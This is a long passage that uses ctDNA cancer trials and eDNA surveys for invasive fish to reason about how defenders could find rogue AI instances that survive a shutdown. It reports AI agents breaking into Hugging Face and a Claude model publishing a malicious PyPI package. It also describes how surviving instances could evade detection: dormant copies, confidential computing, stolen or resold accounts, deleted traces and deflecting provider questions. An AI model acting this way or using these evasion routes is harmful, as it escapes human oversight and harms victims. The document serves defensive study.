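| ctDNA, 16 markers | DNA in plasma | About 1 in 10,000 fragments |
| ctDNA, hundreds or thousands of markers | DNA in plasma | Tumour DNA at 1 in 100,000, or below 1 in a million for the best tests |

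The cell counts and the DNA fractions can't be compared directly. A doctor can get some idea of how much cancer remains from a count of one cancer cell per million in the marrow, but a reading of one tumor DNA fragment per million in plasma also depends on how many cancer cells are dying.

### Whether acting on the result helps

So far, the most dependable use of these tests has been to spare people treatment. *Circulating Tumor DNA Analysis Guiding Adjuvant Therapy in Stage II Colon Cancer* (Tie, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reported the DYNAMIC trial of 455 Australians who had had a colon tumour removed before it reached the lymph nodes. Surgery alone cures more than 80% of such patients, and doctors find it hard to tell who also needs chemotherapy. The trial assigned two thirds of the patients to be treated according to their circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA) results. They received chemotherapy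 if blood taken four or seven weeks after surgery contained tumour DNA, and none if both samples were negative. The other patients' doctors decided in the usual way.

Only 15% of the ctDNA group had chemotherapy, compared with 28% of the others. After two years, 93.5% of the ctDNA group and 92.4% of the others were alive without a relapse, though given the uncertainty in that difference, the ctDNA group's true rate could still have been about four percentage points lower. Koo and colleagues report five-year figures of 88% and 87%. Testing delayed the start of chemotherapy from 53 to 83 days after surgery, but nobody relapsed during the wait.

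*Circulating tumor DNA in gastrointestinal cancers* rightly objects that DYNAMIC could not show whether chemotherapy helped the people who tested positive, because nearly all of them received it. After three years, 86.4% of the treated patients were alive and free of relapse. More than 80% of untreated positive patients in earlier studies relapsed, but they may have differed from DYNAMIC's patients in other ways.

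A German and Austrian trial called CIRCULATE was designed to test whether chemotherapy helps positive patients, by assigning them at random to chemotherapy or observation. Folprecht, Stasik and colleagues (2026), in *Chemotherapy for patients with circulating tumour DNA-positive, stage II colon cancer (CIRCULATE)*, report that the funding ran out before they had found many such patients. Of 26 patients assigned to chemotherapy, 61% were alive and free of disease after three years, against 38% of those assigned to observation. The difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. Leaving out the patients who never started chemotherapy raised the first figure to 77%. This comparison covers only 21 patients against 15, according to CancerNetwork (2026), and it is no longer properly random, since people who don't start chemotherapy may differ from those who do.

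The strongest evidence that treating people who test positive can help comes from bladder cancer. In the IMvigor011 trial, doctors tested people every six weeks for nine months after removing the bladder, and again at a year. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* reports that the trial enrolled 761 people and assigned 250 who tested positive but had clear scans to the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab or a placebo. *Immunotherapy in urological cancers* reports that half of those on the drug were still alive and free of disease after 9.9 months, compared with 4.8 months on placebo. Median survival was 32.8 months on the drug and 21.1 months on placebo.

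Side effects of atezolizumab killed about 2% of the patients who took it in IMvigor011, and the drug's maker, Roche, funded the trial, according to Cancer.fr (2025). The trial also didn't compare waiting for a positive test with treating everyone straight after surgery. An earlier trial, IMvigor010, helps with that question because it gave patients atezolizumab or observation regardless of their ctDNA. Hashimoto and colleagues report that ctDNA-positive patients in IMvigor010 lived longer on the drug than under observation, while negative patients did not.

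#### When stronger treatment didn't help

In the DYNAMIC-III trial, people with colon cancer that had reached the lymph nodes had a blood test five or six weeks after surgery. Half of those who tested positive were assigned to more intensive chemotherapy than their doctors had planned. *Highlights of ASCO 2025* reports that 115 of these 129 people had more intensive treatment, either with an added drug or with the same drugs for six months instead of three, and that 65 received a three-drug combination. Tie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating tumor DNA-guided adjuvant therapy in locally advanced colon cancer*, found that 51% of the 129 were alive without relapse after two years, compared with 61% of those on standard treatment. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it is not good evidence that the more intensive treatment did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

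The test did predict relapse. Three years after surgery, 87% of the patients who tested negative were free of relapse, compared with 49% of those who tested positive. Among the positive patients, that share fell from 77% in the quarter with the least tumour DNA to 23% in the quarter with the most. Doctors could identify the patients at higher risk but had no better treatment to give them. If the surviving cells already resist a family of drugs, giving more of those drugs will probably do little, just as repeating a strike does little against an instance it can't reach.

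Reducing treatment after a negative test was also less reassuring than in DYNAMIC. It cut the use of oxaliplatin, a drug that can damage nerves, from 88.6% to 34.8% of patients. But 85.3% of patients on reduced treatment were free of relapse after three years, compared with 88.1% on standard treatment, and the trial could not rule out a larger drop than its designers were willing to accept.

*Post-adjuvant chemotherapy in ctDNA-positive patients with resected colorectal cancer*, by Bando, Watanabe and colleagues, reports on ALTAIR, a trial of a different drug in Japan and Taiwan. The 243 participants had tumour DNA in their blood but clear scans. They received either a placebo or trifluridine/tipiracil, a chemotherapy for advanced bowel cancer that no longer responds to standard drugs. After six months, 70.5% of those on the drug were free of disease, compared with 45.5% on placebo. By two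 years, the figures were 16.9% and 14.5%. The drug seems to have delayed relapse in some people without curing many, and the difference over the whole trial was not statistically significant. The drug also caused severe blood problems in 73% of those who took it.

Most of ALTAIR's patients joined during routine monitoring, when their cancer had probably passed its nadir, which is already late in the models of two-strike treatment. Even a sensitive test can come too late to help. *Beyond static biomarkers* reports that in c-TRAK TN, a breast cancer trial, many patients already had visible metastases by the time doctors acted on a positive result.

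### What a negative test misses

| Patients with a negative result | Testing | Relapsed or died |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II colon cancer, DYNAMIC, no chemotherapy | Twice, within seven weeks of surgery | 7.5% within three years |
| Stage II colon cancer, CIRCULATE | After surgery | 13% within three years |
| Stage III colon cancer, DYNAMIC-III, reduced or standard chemotherapy | Once, five to six weeks after surgery | 13% within three years |
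| Bladder cancer, IMvigor011, no further treatment | Repeatedly for up to a year | 12% within two years |

Some of these people died of other causes, so the table slightly overstates how often cancer returned. A patient's risk after a negative test also depends on their risk beforehand. Among patients who tested negative in DYNAMIC, 3.3% of those whose tumours looked low-risk had relapsed or died within three years, compared with 14.9% of those whose tumours looked high-risk.

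Some tumours release very little DNA. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a study in which a test found ctDNA in only 19% of patients with adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer. In breast cancer, tests found it in 86% of patients with triple-negative tumours but in 48% of those with a common hormone-sensitive type. Since the DNA comes mostly from dying cells, a small cluster of cancer cells is hard to detect when few of them are dying, even if it could grow again later. A dormant copy of an AI model would be even harder to detect, because it may do nothing observable.

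Little DNA from tumours in some parts of the body reaches the blood, which also leads to missed cancers. The barrier between the brain and the bloodstream holds back DNA from brain tumours, and tumours confined to the lung or the lining of the abdomen often give negative results. *Report from the 24th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference* breaks down 23 relapses in DYNAMIC's ctDNA group. All eight patients whose cancer came back only near the original site had tested negative. Of the 15 with distant relapses, eight had tested positive. The test therefore missed 15 of the 23, but this figure makes the test look worse than it was, because chemotherapy presumably prevented some relapses among patients it had correctly identified.

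*Measurable Residual Disease (MRD) by Flow Cytometry in Adult B-Acute Lymphoblastic Leukaemia* reports that a genetic marker present at diagnosis may also disappear later, and that only 40% to 50% of patients with acute myeloid leukaemia have a suitable marker to begin with. A tumour-informed ctDNA test can't detect mutations that arise during treatment, because the laboratory chose its markers from the original tumour. One remedy is to search the plasma for mutations without relying on the tumour sample. Koo and colleagues describe such a method, which found 87% of residual disease in one group of colon cancer patients and all of it in another, with a false alarm rate of 5%, but larger studies have yet to confirm these results.

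Repeating the test catches many remnants that were too small to detect the first time. For bowel cancer, Koo and colleagues estimate that one test predicts about 60% of relapses, and a series predicts between 85% and 95%. *ctDNA-based detection of residual disease* reports a similar rise in lung cancer, from 61.5% to 86%. In ALTAIR, 113 of the 243 patients tested negative a month after surgery and positive only later.

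Repeated testing also reveals negative results that don't last. In 63 of ALTAIR's patients, tumour DNA disappeared from the blood during the trial and then came back, and 45 of them relapsed or died. Among the 25 patients in whom it disappeared and stayed away, five relapsed or died. Part of this difference arises because a patient who relapses early has little time to stay negative. But a doctor who stopped testing at the first negative result could not have told the two groups apart.

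### Four conditions, and whether rogue AI would meet them

MRD testing depends on knowing the marker in advance. If somebody steals model weights that a developer has kept secret, defenders know what to look for because the developer has the original file. If the model is openly published, finding the file doesn't identify a rogue instance, since legitimate users have the same file. An agent on a hosted model has text files that can change as it works, so it is more like a leukaemia without a stable marker.

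The test also depends on blood, which passes through most of the body. Ten millilitres can contain DNA from a tumour that nobody has located. The internet has no equivalent. Cloud companies see only their own customers, network operators see only their own traffic, and a copy on a disconnected disk sends nothing to either. Defenders therefore have to examine the possible hiding places themselves. If ten survivors were scattered at random over a million servers, defenders would have to check about 26% of the servers for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

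Laboratories can state a detection limit because they calibrate their tests, for example by mixing known amounts of cancer DNA into healthy samples and recording how often they find it. Different laboratories' results also need to agree. *Approach to the Adult Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Patient* describes how European laboratories built common standards for leukaemia by first mapping what normal marrow cells look like. Blood tests for colon cancer may be less standardised. Tumour DNA was found in 15% of patients in the DYNAMIC trial and 2.9% in CIRCULATE. CIRCULATE excluded one type of tumour, but that seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Defenders could probably calibrate their search for rogue AI, at least where companies cooperate, by placing harmless known copies on some machines and counting how many the search finds. They would also need to know what ordinary AI use looks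 like on those machines.

Finally, oncologists can find out when a test has missed cancer. DYNAMIC's patients had scans every six months for two years and another at three years, which usually revealed false negatives, and researchers could calculate a relapse rate from hundreds of patients. Defenders could measure how often their search finds a planted copy, but they would have no record of how often a rogue population regrew after a search that found nothing. Waiting to see whether it regrows would also be far more dangerous than waiting for a relapse in a trial, where one patient's cancer doesn't spread to the others.

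## How ecologists find rare species from DNA in the water

Lake water mixes much less than blood does, so ecologists looking for the last few fish in a lake have to decide where to take samples as well as how many to take. This makes their problem closer to the defenders'. They look for environmental DNA (eDNA), the DNA that organisms shed into water, soil or air. *Application of environmental DNA analysis to inform invasive fish eradication operations* describes a search for topmouth gudgeon, a small invasive fish, in English ponds after an attempt to eradicate it. Water samples confirmed that a small population had survived in one pond, and both the samples and trapping indicated that six others were probably clear.

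### From a fish to a positive result

Fish release DNA in faeces, eggs, sperm and loose cells. Currents spread it while sunlight, bacteria and enzymes break it down. *Potential of Environmental DNA to Evaluate Northern Pike (Esox lucius) Eradication Efforts* describes how Dunker, Sepulveda and colleagues (2016) looked for the remaining DNA of northern pike, a predator that people introduced to lakes in southern Alaska, where it eats young salmon.

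At most sampling points the crew filled a one-litre bottle with equal amounts of water from near the bottom, the middle and just below the surface. They rinsed the equipment with bleach between points. Within 24 hours they drew the water through filters with pores of about a thousandth of a millimetre. A laboratory then dissolved the material on the filters and purified the DNA into 120 microlitres of liquid. It tested the liquid with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which roughly doubles the number of copies of one chosen stretch of DNA in each cycle. If the pike sequence was there, a fluorescent probe gave a signal within 50 cycles. Each reaction also contained a known piece of DNA as a positive control. If that failed to multiply too, something in the water had blocked the reaction, and the negative result was not evidence that pike DNA was absent.

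Each reaction used 4 microlitres, so three reactions tested a tenth of the liquid. If the liquid had contained ten copies of the pike sequence, the chance that the three reactions included at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Oncologists face the same sampling limit when they test a tube of blood. Schultz and Lance (2015), in *Modeling the Sensitivity of Field Surveys for Detection of Environmental DNA (eDNA)*, model five steps at which a survey can lose its target: filtering, extraction, taking a portion to test, PCR, and sequencing to confirm the species. For bighead and silver carp in Chicago's waterways, their model gives a high chance of a miss when the water contains little DNA.

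The laboratory also needs a rule for what counts as a positive. Dunker and colleagues ran three reactions per sample and called the sample positive if all three gave a signal. If only one or two did, they ran three more and called the sample positive if any of those gave a signal. Suppose a reaction gives a false signal 1% of the time. If one signal were enough, about 5 of 179 clean samples would come out positive. With the rerun, the expected number is 0.16. The rule reduces sensitivity only a little. When each reaction has an even chance of detecting the DNA, the chance of a positive falls from 88% to 78%. But rerunning doesn't help if pike DNA got into the bottle by accident, because the second run will probably find it again.

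### How many samples a survey needs

A sample reveals a fish only if the bottle contains its DNA and the laboratory then detects it. Call the probability that the bottle contains the DNA θ. If each of K reactions detects the DNA with probability p, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance that J independent samples from an occupied lake detect the species is then

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1-\left[1-\theta\left(1-(1-p)^K\right)\right]^J$$

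With θ = 0.2, p = 0.5 and three reactions, each sample has a 0.2 × 0.875 = 17.5% chance of detecting the species. The number of samples needed rises quickly as the DNA gets rarer.

| Chance that a bottle contains the DNA (θ) | Samples needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 341 |

If θ falls in proportion to the number of fish, finding the last fish takes roughly fifty times as many samples as finding a population of fifty.

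As with blood tests, more laboratory work on each sample barely reduces the number of samples needed. Even a perfect test would only cut it from 16 to 14. With one reaction per sample instead of three, the survey would need 29 samples but only 29 reactions instead of 48, so it is better to take more samples when they are easy to collect.

Detection rates can vary greatly between species in the same lake. *Freshwater research summary Lake Puketi*, from New Zealand's Department of Conservation, reports a March 2025 survey that found rudd DNA in all 15 samples, catfish DNA in five and goldfish DNA in two. If two in 15 is the true detection rate for goldfish, an identical survey would miss them about 12% of the time. GBIF's *Kenai National Wildlife Refuge Aquatic Invasive Fish Surveys* records 119 samples from 16 Alaskan lakes selected for a pike survey in 2023, or about seven per lake. If each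 sample had a 17.5% chance of detecting pike, seven samples would detect them 74% of the time.

The formula also gives every bottle the same θ, but in reality the chance of detection falls with distance from the fish. Dunker and colleagues put four or five live pike in perforated barrels in each of four lakes and sampled the water a week later. The estimated chance of detection was 89% one metre from a barrel, 57% at ten metres and 27% at forty. A 95% chance of detection would take two independent samples at one metre and ten at forty. Ten bottles from one corner of a lake are therefore much weaker evidence than ten spread around it, and the best places to sample are the weed beds where pike live.

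Work on very low densities has produced some rules of thumb for how many samples to take. *Detecting low densities of koi carp and other pest fish species* found that eight samples per kilometre of shoreline worked best for scarce koi carp in two New Zealand lakes, but did not establish how many would give high confidence. In three other small lakes, *Optimal sample type and number vary in small shallow lakes* recommends at least twelve sites with eight replicates each for water, but only six sites with five each for sediment from the lake bed. Needing fewer samples makes sediment attractive for finding a new invader, but it is a poor choice after an eradication because it can preserve DNA for years after the fish have gone.

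*Tradeoffs of a portable, field-based environmental DNA platform* describes a kit that gave results in about an hour, while laboratories take days to months. In eight Alaskan lakes, the kit was less sensitive than the laboratory methods, so it could miss DNA that they would detect. Substances in the water also blocked its reactions more often.

### The last carp in Tasmania

In 1995 Tasmania's Inland Fisheries Service found European carp in two connected lakes, Crescent (23 km²) and Sorell (53 km²). It couldn't drain the lakes, and it couldn't poison them because they hold a native fish found nowhere else. Crews instead used nets, traps and electric current, and fenced off the marshes where carp spawn. *Carp Functionally Eradicated from Tasmania* (Yick, 2023) reports that by 2023 they had removed 7,797 carp from Crescent and 41,504 from Sorell.

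A team led by Elise Furlan of the University of Canberra surveyed both lakes for carp DNA and published the results in *eDNA surveys to detect species at very low densities* (2019). The survey detected the small population in Sorell, but the team calculated that detecting it confidently as it shrank further would take an "exponential increase" in samples and cost. In Crescent, where crews had caught the last carp in 2007, the results were negative, consistent with the carp being gone, but the researchers had little confidence in them.

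The Lake Sorell trial was probably also easier than a real search. According to the Inland Fisheries Service's *Lake Sorell chosen as site for national eDNA trials*, its crew led the visiting scientist to places where they knew there were carp, so that she could sample at various distances. A crew that doesn't know where the survivors are should expect a lower detection rate.

Netting also became much less productive. The Inland Fisheries Service's *Carp Management Program Annual Report 2019-20* (2020) gives the effort in Lake Sorell for nets that crews set without guidance from tagged fish, in units of 100 metres of net in the water for an hour.

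| Season | Netting effort | Carp caught | Effort per carp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 149,908 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 2018–19 | 205,671 | 30 | 6,900 |
| 2019–20 | 159,171 | 4 | 39,800 |

In August 2020 the agency estimated that fewer than five carp remained in Sorell, but crews then caught eight more. After the first three, the Tasmanian Government announced in *Carp eradication program achieving very encouraging results* that "few, if any" seemed to be left. Crews caught the other five after that announcement. Surveys had found no young fish for years, so all eight had probably been in the lake when the agency made its estimate. The estimate was wrong, though still good by most standards for a lake of 53 square kilometres.

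Low catches can also mean that the fish aren't moving. The Inland Fisheries Service's *Carp Management Program Annual Report 2021-22* (2022) reports that crews caught four carp that season, one more than the year before, with far less netting. High water and warm weather had drawn the fish towards the marshes to spawn.

In 2023 the agency declared the carp in Sorell "functionally eradicated", meaning that the few that might remain could not breed. A disease had made many males sterile, and crews had caught the last fertile one in December 2018. After that the agency looked for offspring instead of adults. Its *Final juvenile carp survey conducted in Lake Sorell* reports a third year without any, after 66 nets spent a combined 6,128 hours in the water in March 2025. Looking for offspring is sensible because a successful spawning produces many young fish, which should be easier to find than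 two adults. Defenders could hardly risk waiting for offspring in this way.

### Judas fish

Carp gather in groups, so from 1997 crews at Lake Crescent put radio transmitters in captured males, released them and netted the groups they joined. Rangers had used goats in a similar way in the Galápagos. Patil, Purser and Nicholson (2014), in *Development and deployment of sterile 'Judas fish' to assist carp eradication*, credit the "Judas" carp with about 63% of the carp caught in the lake from 1997 until the last one was caught in 2007.

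The technique set the Lake Sorell campaign back by several years. By 2009 crews had reduced the lake's carp to an estimated population of fewer than 50. Then an unusually wet summer flooded the marshes, and the Judas males mated with the remaining females. According to Patil, Purser and Nicholson, no other males contributed to that spawning. The agency began sterilising its Judas fish by cutting and tying their sperm ducts. This worked in about 77% of cases. In the rest, the fish regrew a path for the sperm.

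Judas fish were less useful at the very end. In 2019–20 crews caught five carp, four in nets set without the help of Judas fish and one from an electrofishing boat. Perhaps too few carp were left to form groups. Some carp had also tended to stay in their own area unless a group was forming, so tagged fish would have been a poor guide to them.

Defenders could try something similar by leaving one surviving instance running under observation and recording which machines and accounts it contacts. This is an inference from the fish and goat cases. Defenders would have to be sure that the watched instance could not copy itself, a danger illustrated by the 2009 spawning, and they would learn nothing about survivors it never contacted.

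### Traces that outlast the animals

Once the source of DNA is gone, its concentration in the water falls. If half of it disappears every h days, the concentration after t days is

$$C(t)=C_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

where C₀ is the concentration at the start. A thousandfold fall takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 half-lives. That is ten days if the half-life is one day and seventy if it is a week. Cold and darkness slow the decay, and the formula assumes that no new DNA enters the water.

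That assumption doesn't hold for dead fish. Dunker and colleagues put between 26 and 62 kilograms of pike carcasses into each of three small lakes in summer and sampled the water within a metre of the carcasses. They then studied four larger lakes that the state had treated in October 2014 with rotenone, a poison that stops fish from using oxygen. Ice kept them from sampling those lakes until May, about 230 days after the treatment.

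| When the team sampled | Samples with pike DNA |
|---|---|
| 7 days after adding carcasses | 13 of 24 |
| 35 days after adding carcasses | 2 of 24 |
| 70 days after adding carcasses | 0 of 24 |
| Before the rotenone treatment | 70 of 85 |
| About 230 days after the rotenone treatment | 3 of 179 |

The three late positives came from three different lakes. The researchers attribute them to carcasses or sediment, with good reason. They had left carcasses from another experiment in one of the lakes and had seen dead pike frozen into the ice of the other two. Gill nets caught an estimated 1,825 pike before the treatment and no fish after it, though the netting effort before the treatment was a little over three times as great.

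The poison and the nets are stronger evidence for that conclusion than the DNA. The team took one sample per 2.3 hectares, so evenly spaced samples would have been about 150 metres apart, yet their own experiment had found only a 27% chance of detection at 40 metres. They concentrated on the weed beds that pike prefer, and a free pike moves around, so the survey was probably better than the spacing suggests, but it could still have missed one or two fish.

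A slow leak of old DNA from sediment is harder to deal with than a carcass, because the concentration stops falling once the leak balances the decay. If the sediment releases a thousandth as much DNA as the original population did, the average concentration would be about the same as if one fish in a thousand had survived, and no single measurement could distinguish the two. Dunker and colleagues recommend sampling again and then setting nets where the positives occur. Repeated positives or rising concentrations would suggest live fish.

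Defenders may not have time for repeat sampling. In the earlier example of twenty surviving instances, waiting ten days for old traces to fade would nearly halve the second strike's chance of destroying them all. Some fisheries managers don't wait for proof of survivors. *Environmental DNA sampling informs fish eradication efforts* argues that crews are so unlikely to detect the last fish in a stream that they can ensure success only by treating the whole system repeatedly.

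### Contamination and false positives

DNA can also reach a sample from a boat, a glove or the laboratory. Crews check for this with blanks, bottles of pure water that go through the same handling as the real samples. In one of Dunker and colleagues' lakes, five of eight samples contained pike DNA before the team had put any pike in. State crews had removed about 30 pike from that lake in 2011, two years earlier, and intensive netting had found none since. Old DNA from the sediment or contamination could explain the result, but the team couldn't tell which because it had taken no blanks at that stage.

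Clean blanks are only modest reassurance. The survey after the rotenone treatment included about 27 blanks, all negative. If contamination affected 1.7% of bottles, enough to account for all three positives, there would still be a 63% chance that 27 blanks would all be clean. Blanks also can't reveal the carcass problem, in which DNA in the lake from dead pike is mistaken for evidence of a live one.

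This ambiguity became a public dispute near Chicago, where canals connect Lake Michigan to the Mississippi basin. Bighead and silver carp are established in the basin, and electric barriers are meant to keep them out of the Great Lakes. Surveys repeatedly found carp DNA beyond the barriers, but crews caught hardly any carp there. Either the carp were too scarce to net, or their DNA had arrived without them, for instance in bird droppings, on boats or in sewage. *Validation of eDNA Surveillance Sensitivity for Detection of Asian Carps* (Mahon, Jerde and colleagues, 2013) tested how sensitive the DNA method was, which helps with interpreting negatives but doesn't settle where a positive came from. The small number of captures doesn't settle it either, because nets miss rare fish too.

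Statistical models can account for false positives by adding a second rate. Let d be the chance that a sample from an occupied lake tests positive, and f the chance that a sample from an empty lake tests positive. Each positive sample multiplies the odds that the lake is occupied by d/f, and each negative sample multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). With d = 0.175, as in the 16-sample survey, and f = 0.01, the results mean the following.

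| Positives among 16 samples | Effect on the odds that the lake is occupied |
|---|---|
| 0 | Divides them by 18 |
| 1 | Multiplies them by 1.1 |
| 2 | Multiplies them by 24 |
| 3 | Multiplies them by 500 |

A single positive here is almost no evidence that the species is present, because the 15 negatives offset it. Two positives are fairly strong evidence if the errors are independent. But one dirty boat could easily contaminate several bottles, which would make two positives much weaker evidence.

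The difficulty is knowing d and f. If 2% of samples from a lake test positive, the lake may hold a few fish that the survey rarely detects, or it may hold none and the test may have a 2% false-positive rate. Ecologists can't tell which from the survey alone, so they need outside information, such as captured fish or samples from a similar lake known to have none.

### Why concentration is a poor guide to numbers

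The amount of DNA in the water can be a poor guide to the number of fish. In the carcass experiment, two of the lakes received almost the same weight of dead pike for their volume, 7,030 and 7,219 grams per 10,000 cubic metres. A week later, none of the eight samples from the first lake contained pike DNA, while all eight from the second did.

In most surveys, the amount of DNA in a sample depends partly on distance, since one fish beside the bottle can contribute more than many across the lake. It also depends on temperature, currents and the rate of decay. In the experiment with live pike, samples taken forty metres from a barrel had about as little DNA as the unexplained positives from before the pike arrived. A low reading could therefore come from a distant live fish or from no fish. *Catching common carp with eDNA in Thailand's rivers* reports DNA concentrations and a separate estimate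 of the probability that carp occupied each site, which avoids treating concentration as a count of fish.

### What carries over to software

An AI instance would probably leave traces that outlast it, including log entries, files that no running program uses, and login details saved for reuse. Finding a trace after a strike shows that an instance was active at some point, but not that it is still running. The trace may also be far from the instance that left it, as when one company logs a request from an instance on another company's machine. As with DNA, the number of traces is a poor guide to how many instances there were, because one very active instance can write more log entries than ten less active ones.

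Unlike DNA, log entries usually record the time, so defenders could set aside everything from before the strike without waiting for it to decay. They would still have to watch for the software equivalent of a carcass, such as a scheduled task that a destroyed instance set up and that keeps writing new entries. Defenders who wait could also lose the evidence all at once, rather than gradually as with DNA, because a company may delete its logs after a fixed number of days.

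The detection formula also applies to surviving AI instances if θ is the chance that a set of records contains a trace of one and p is the chance that a scan recognises that trace. Scanning the same records again can make up for a low p, but if θ is low, defenders have to examine more places. If they plant known copies to estimate both rates, they should make sure that any that escape cannot replicate. Dunker and colleagues took a similar precaution by putting only male pike in their barrels, so that any that escaped could not breed.

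The biggest difference is that an AI instance, unlike a fish, might delete its traces or leave misleading ones. Even if none tried to hide, the first strike would tend to miss the instances that left the fewest traces. Detection rates measured on planted copies, or on instances that the first strike caught, would then be too high for the survivors. If defenders believed that θ, the chance of detecting a survivor in one sample, was 0.2 when it was really 0.02, the 14 samples they expected to give a 95% chance of detection would give about 25%.

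## Searching cloud accounts and provider records

Nobody can search every part of the cloud for surviving instances. A company that can read what an instance writes, for example, often can't tell where it runs. Defenders would have to combine partial information from model developers, cloud companies, and the people whose accounts the instances use.

### Who can see what

A developer that hosts a model handles every prompt and answer and knows which account sent each request. When the developer runs agents itself for training or testing, it can also keep transcripts of the model's written reasoning, its commands and their results. None of this covers a stolen copy of the weights on someone else's machine, because that copy can run without contacting the developer.

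A cloud company knows who pays for a machine, where the customer logs in from, which processors the customer uses and how heavily, and how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally read the machine's files or memory. The account holder can read both, but only on their own machines. An account holder whose machines were broken into may not have noticed, and if an instance opened the account itself, there is no honest account holder to ask.

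The table applies this to the four things that can survive a strike. It is based on how these services normally work, because nobody has yet searched them for a surviving rogue population.

| What remains | Developer sees | Cloud company sees | Account holder can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance with its own weights | Nothing | Payment, heavy processor use, traffic | The program and the weights |
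| Dormant copy | Nothing | A large stored file | The file |
| Agent on a hosted model | Every prompt and answer | A small machine with regular traffic | The program and its text files |
| Foothold | Nothing until an instance uses it | Perhaps a login from an unusual place | An unfamiliar login, program or note |

Dormant copies are the hardest to find in a cloud company's records. Cloud storage typically costs about two cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping the 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's experiments would cost less than three dollars a month, too little to notice on a company's bill. The cloud company could compare stored files with the fingerprint of the stolen weights, but an ordinary fingerprint no longer matches if the file changes at all, and the comparison is useless for files the customer has encrypted.

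A developer can see agents on models it hosts more easily than any others, but it has far too many records for people to read, so it must decide what to examine first. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI says it prioritized its review of past agent activity by the type and severity of the effect on outsiders. That order makes sense for finding victims but would be poor for finding surviving instances, because one that harmed nobody would come last even if it could restart the whole population.

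### What customer checks add and what they miss

Checking customers' identities when they open accounts should make it harder for surviving instances to replace the accounts they lose. The models in UK AISI's replication tests could not pass an identity check. The checks also give investigators names to follow up, though the names may be false.

The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. It had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later, which left the companies to set their own checks. Even a final rule would not have helped much in finding surviving rogue instances, because an instance that only runs a finished model does no training, and one that uses an American victim's account looks like an American customer.

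Stolen accounts are the main weakness of identity checks, because the real owner has already passed the check. Resale is another weakness, because a reseller buys capacity in bulk and rents it out in smaller amounts, so the cloud company may know only the reseller. Access to hosted models is also resold. ITPro reports that criminals exploit promotional offers and sell the access at a discount on underground forums. A developer that closes one such account may cut off many users at once, and it can't tell from the account's name which of them, if any, was a rogue agent.

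Confidential computing uses special processors to encrypt a machine's memory, so that even the cloud company can't read it while a program runs. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want that. The company can still see the bill, the type of processor and the volume of traffic, but it can't read the memory to find out which model is running.

Companies also watch for abuse after a customer has signed up, for example by flagging sudden jumps in processor use. Such rules would flag far more legitimate customers than rogue instances, because rogue instances would be so rare. Suppose 100,000 customers rent processors suitable for large models, and ten of them are rogue instances. A rule that flags nine in ten rogue instances and one in a hundred legitimate customers would flag nine rogue instances and about 1,000 legitimate customers. Running a second check on those customers, with the same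 error rates and independent errors, would leave about eight rogue instances and ten legitimate customers. Investigators could handle eighteen cases, but the two checks would have missed about two of the ten rogue instances.

### Sharing what each company knows

In the Hugging Face case, each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see an AI agent in its systems but couldn't tell whose it was, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

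Companies can shorten such delays by sharing indicators, such as network addresses, account names and file fingerprints, that may identify the same intruder elsewhere. In August 2026 more than 120 technology organisations proposed a common mechanism for tracking and reporting rogue agents. The proposal does not oblige anyone to report, and the mechanism's value for finding surviving instances would depend on how quickly reports arrive and what they contain. A description of what went wrong helps other developers fix their tests, but a cloud company searching its accounts needs the addresses and fingerprints, preferably within hours.

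Routine enforcement against abuse can destroy evidence of a surviving AI unless companies report what they remove. In one incident described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of software for the Python language. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The removal didn't lead anyone back to Claude, and Anthropic found the incident later in its own transcripts. After a strike, a cloud company might likewise close an account for ordinary abuse without realising that a surviving AI was using it.

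### Illicit mining as a precedent

Cloud companies have years of practice at finding cryptocurrency miners, unwanted programs that use a lot of computing power. Criminals break into accounts to run these programs, earning digital coins while the account's owner pays for the computing. Google examined 50 recently compromised cloud machines in 2021 and found that intruders had used 86% of them for mining. In 58% of cases, they had downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. Mining is probably overrepresented in that sample because somebody eventually questions the bill it runs up, while intruders who use little computing power may go unnoticed.

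Mining programs can be detected because they contain recognisable code and usually contact mining pools (groups of miners who share work and earnings) at known addresses. Google Cloud can scan the memory of its customers' rented machines from outside for known mining programs, except on machines that use confidential computing.

Cloud providers don't always stop suspicious activity when they notice it. American prosecutors charged a Nebraska man with obtaining $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers to mine cryptocurrency between January and August 2021. He used several names and company identities, and deflected the providers' questions about his usage and unpaid bills. He later pleaded guilty. A rogue instance with a plausible company name and a working email address might also gain time by answering questions, and it might draw less suspicion than he did if it paid its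 bills.

A memory scan could also look for stolen weights a developer has kept secret, and a match would be strong evidence. It would help much less with an openly published model, because legitimate customers run those too. A rogue instance also doesn't have to contact anything as distinctive as a mining pool, and an agent that calls a hosted model barely uses its own machine's processor. So the success of mining detection is only mildly encouraging.

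### Anthropic's scans

The best evidence on how well a developer can search its own records comes from Anthropic. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. It examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. These involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

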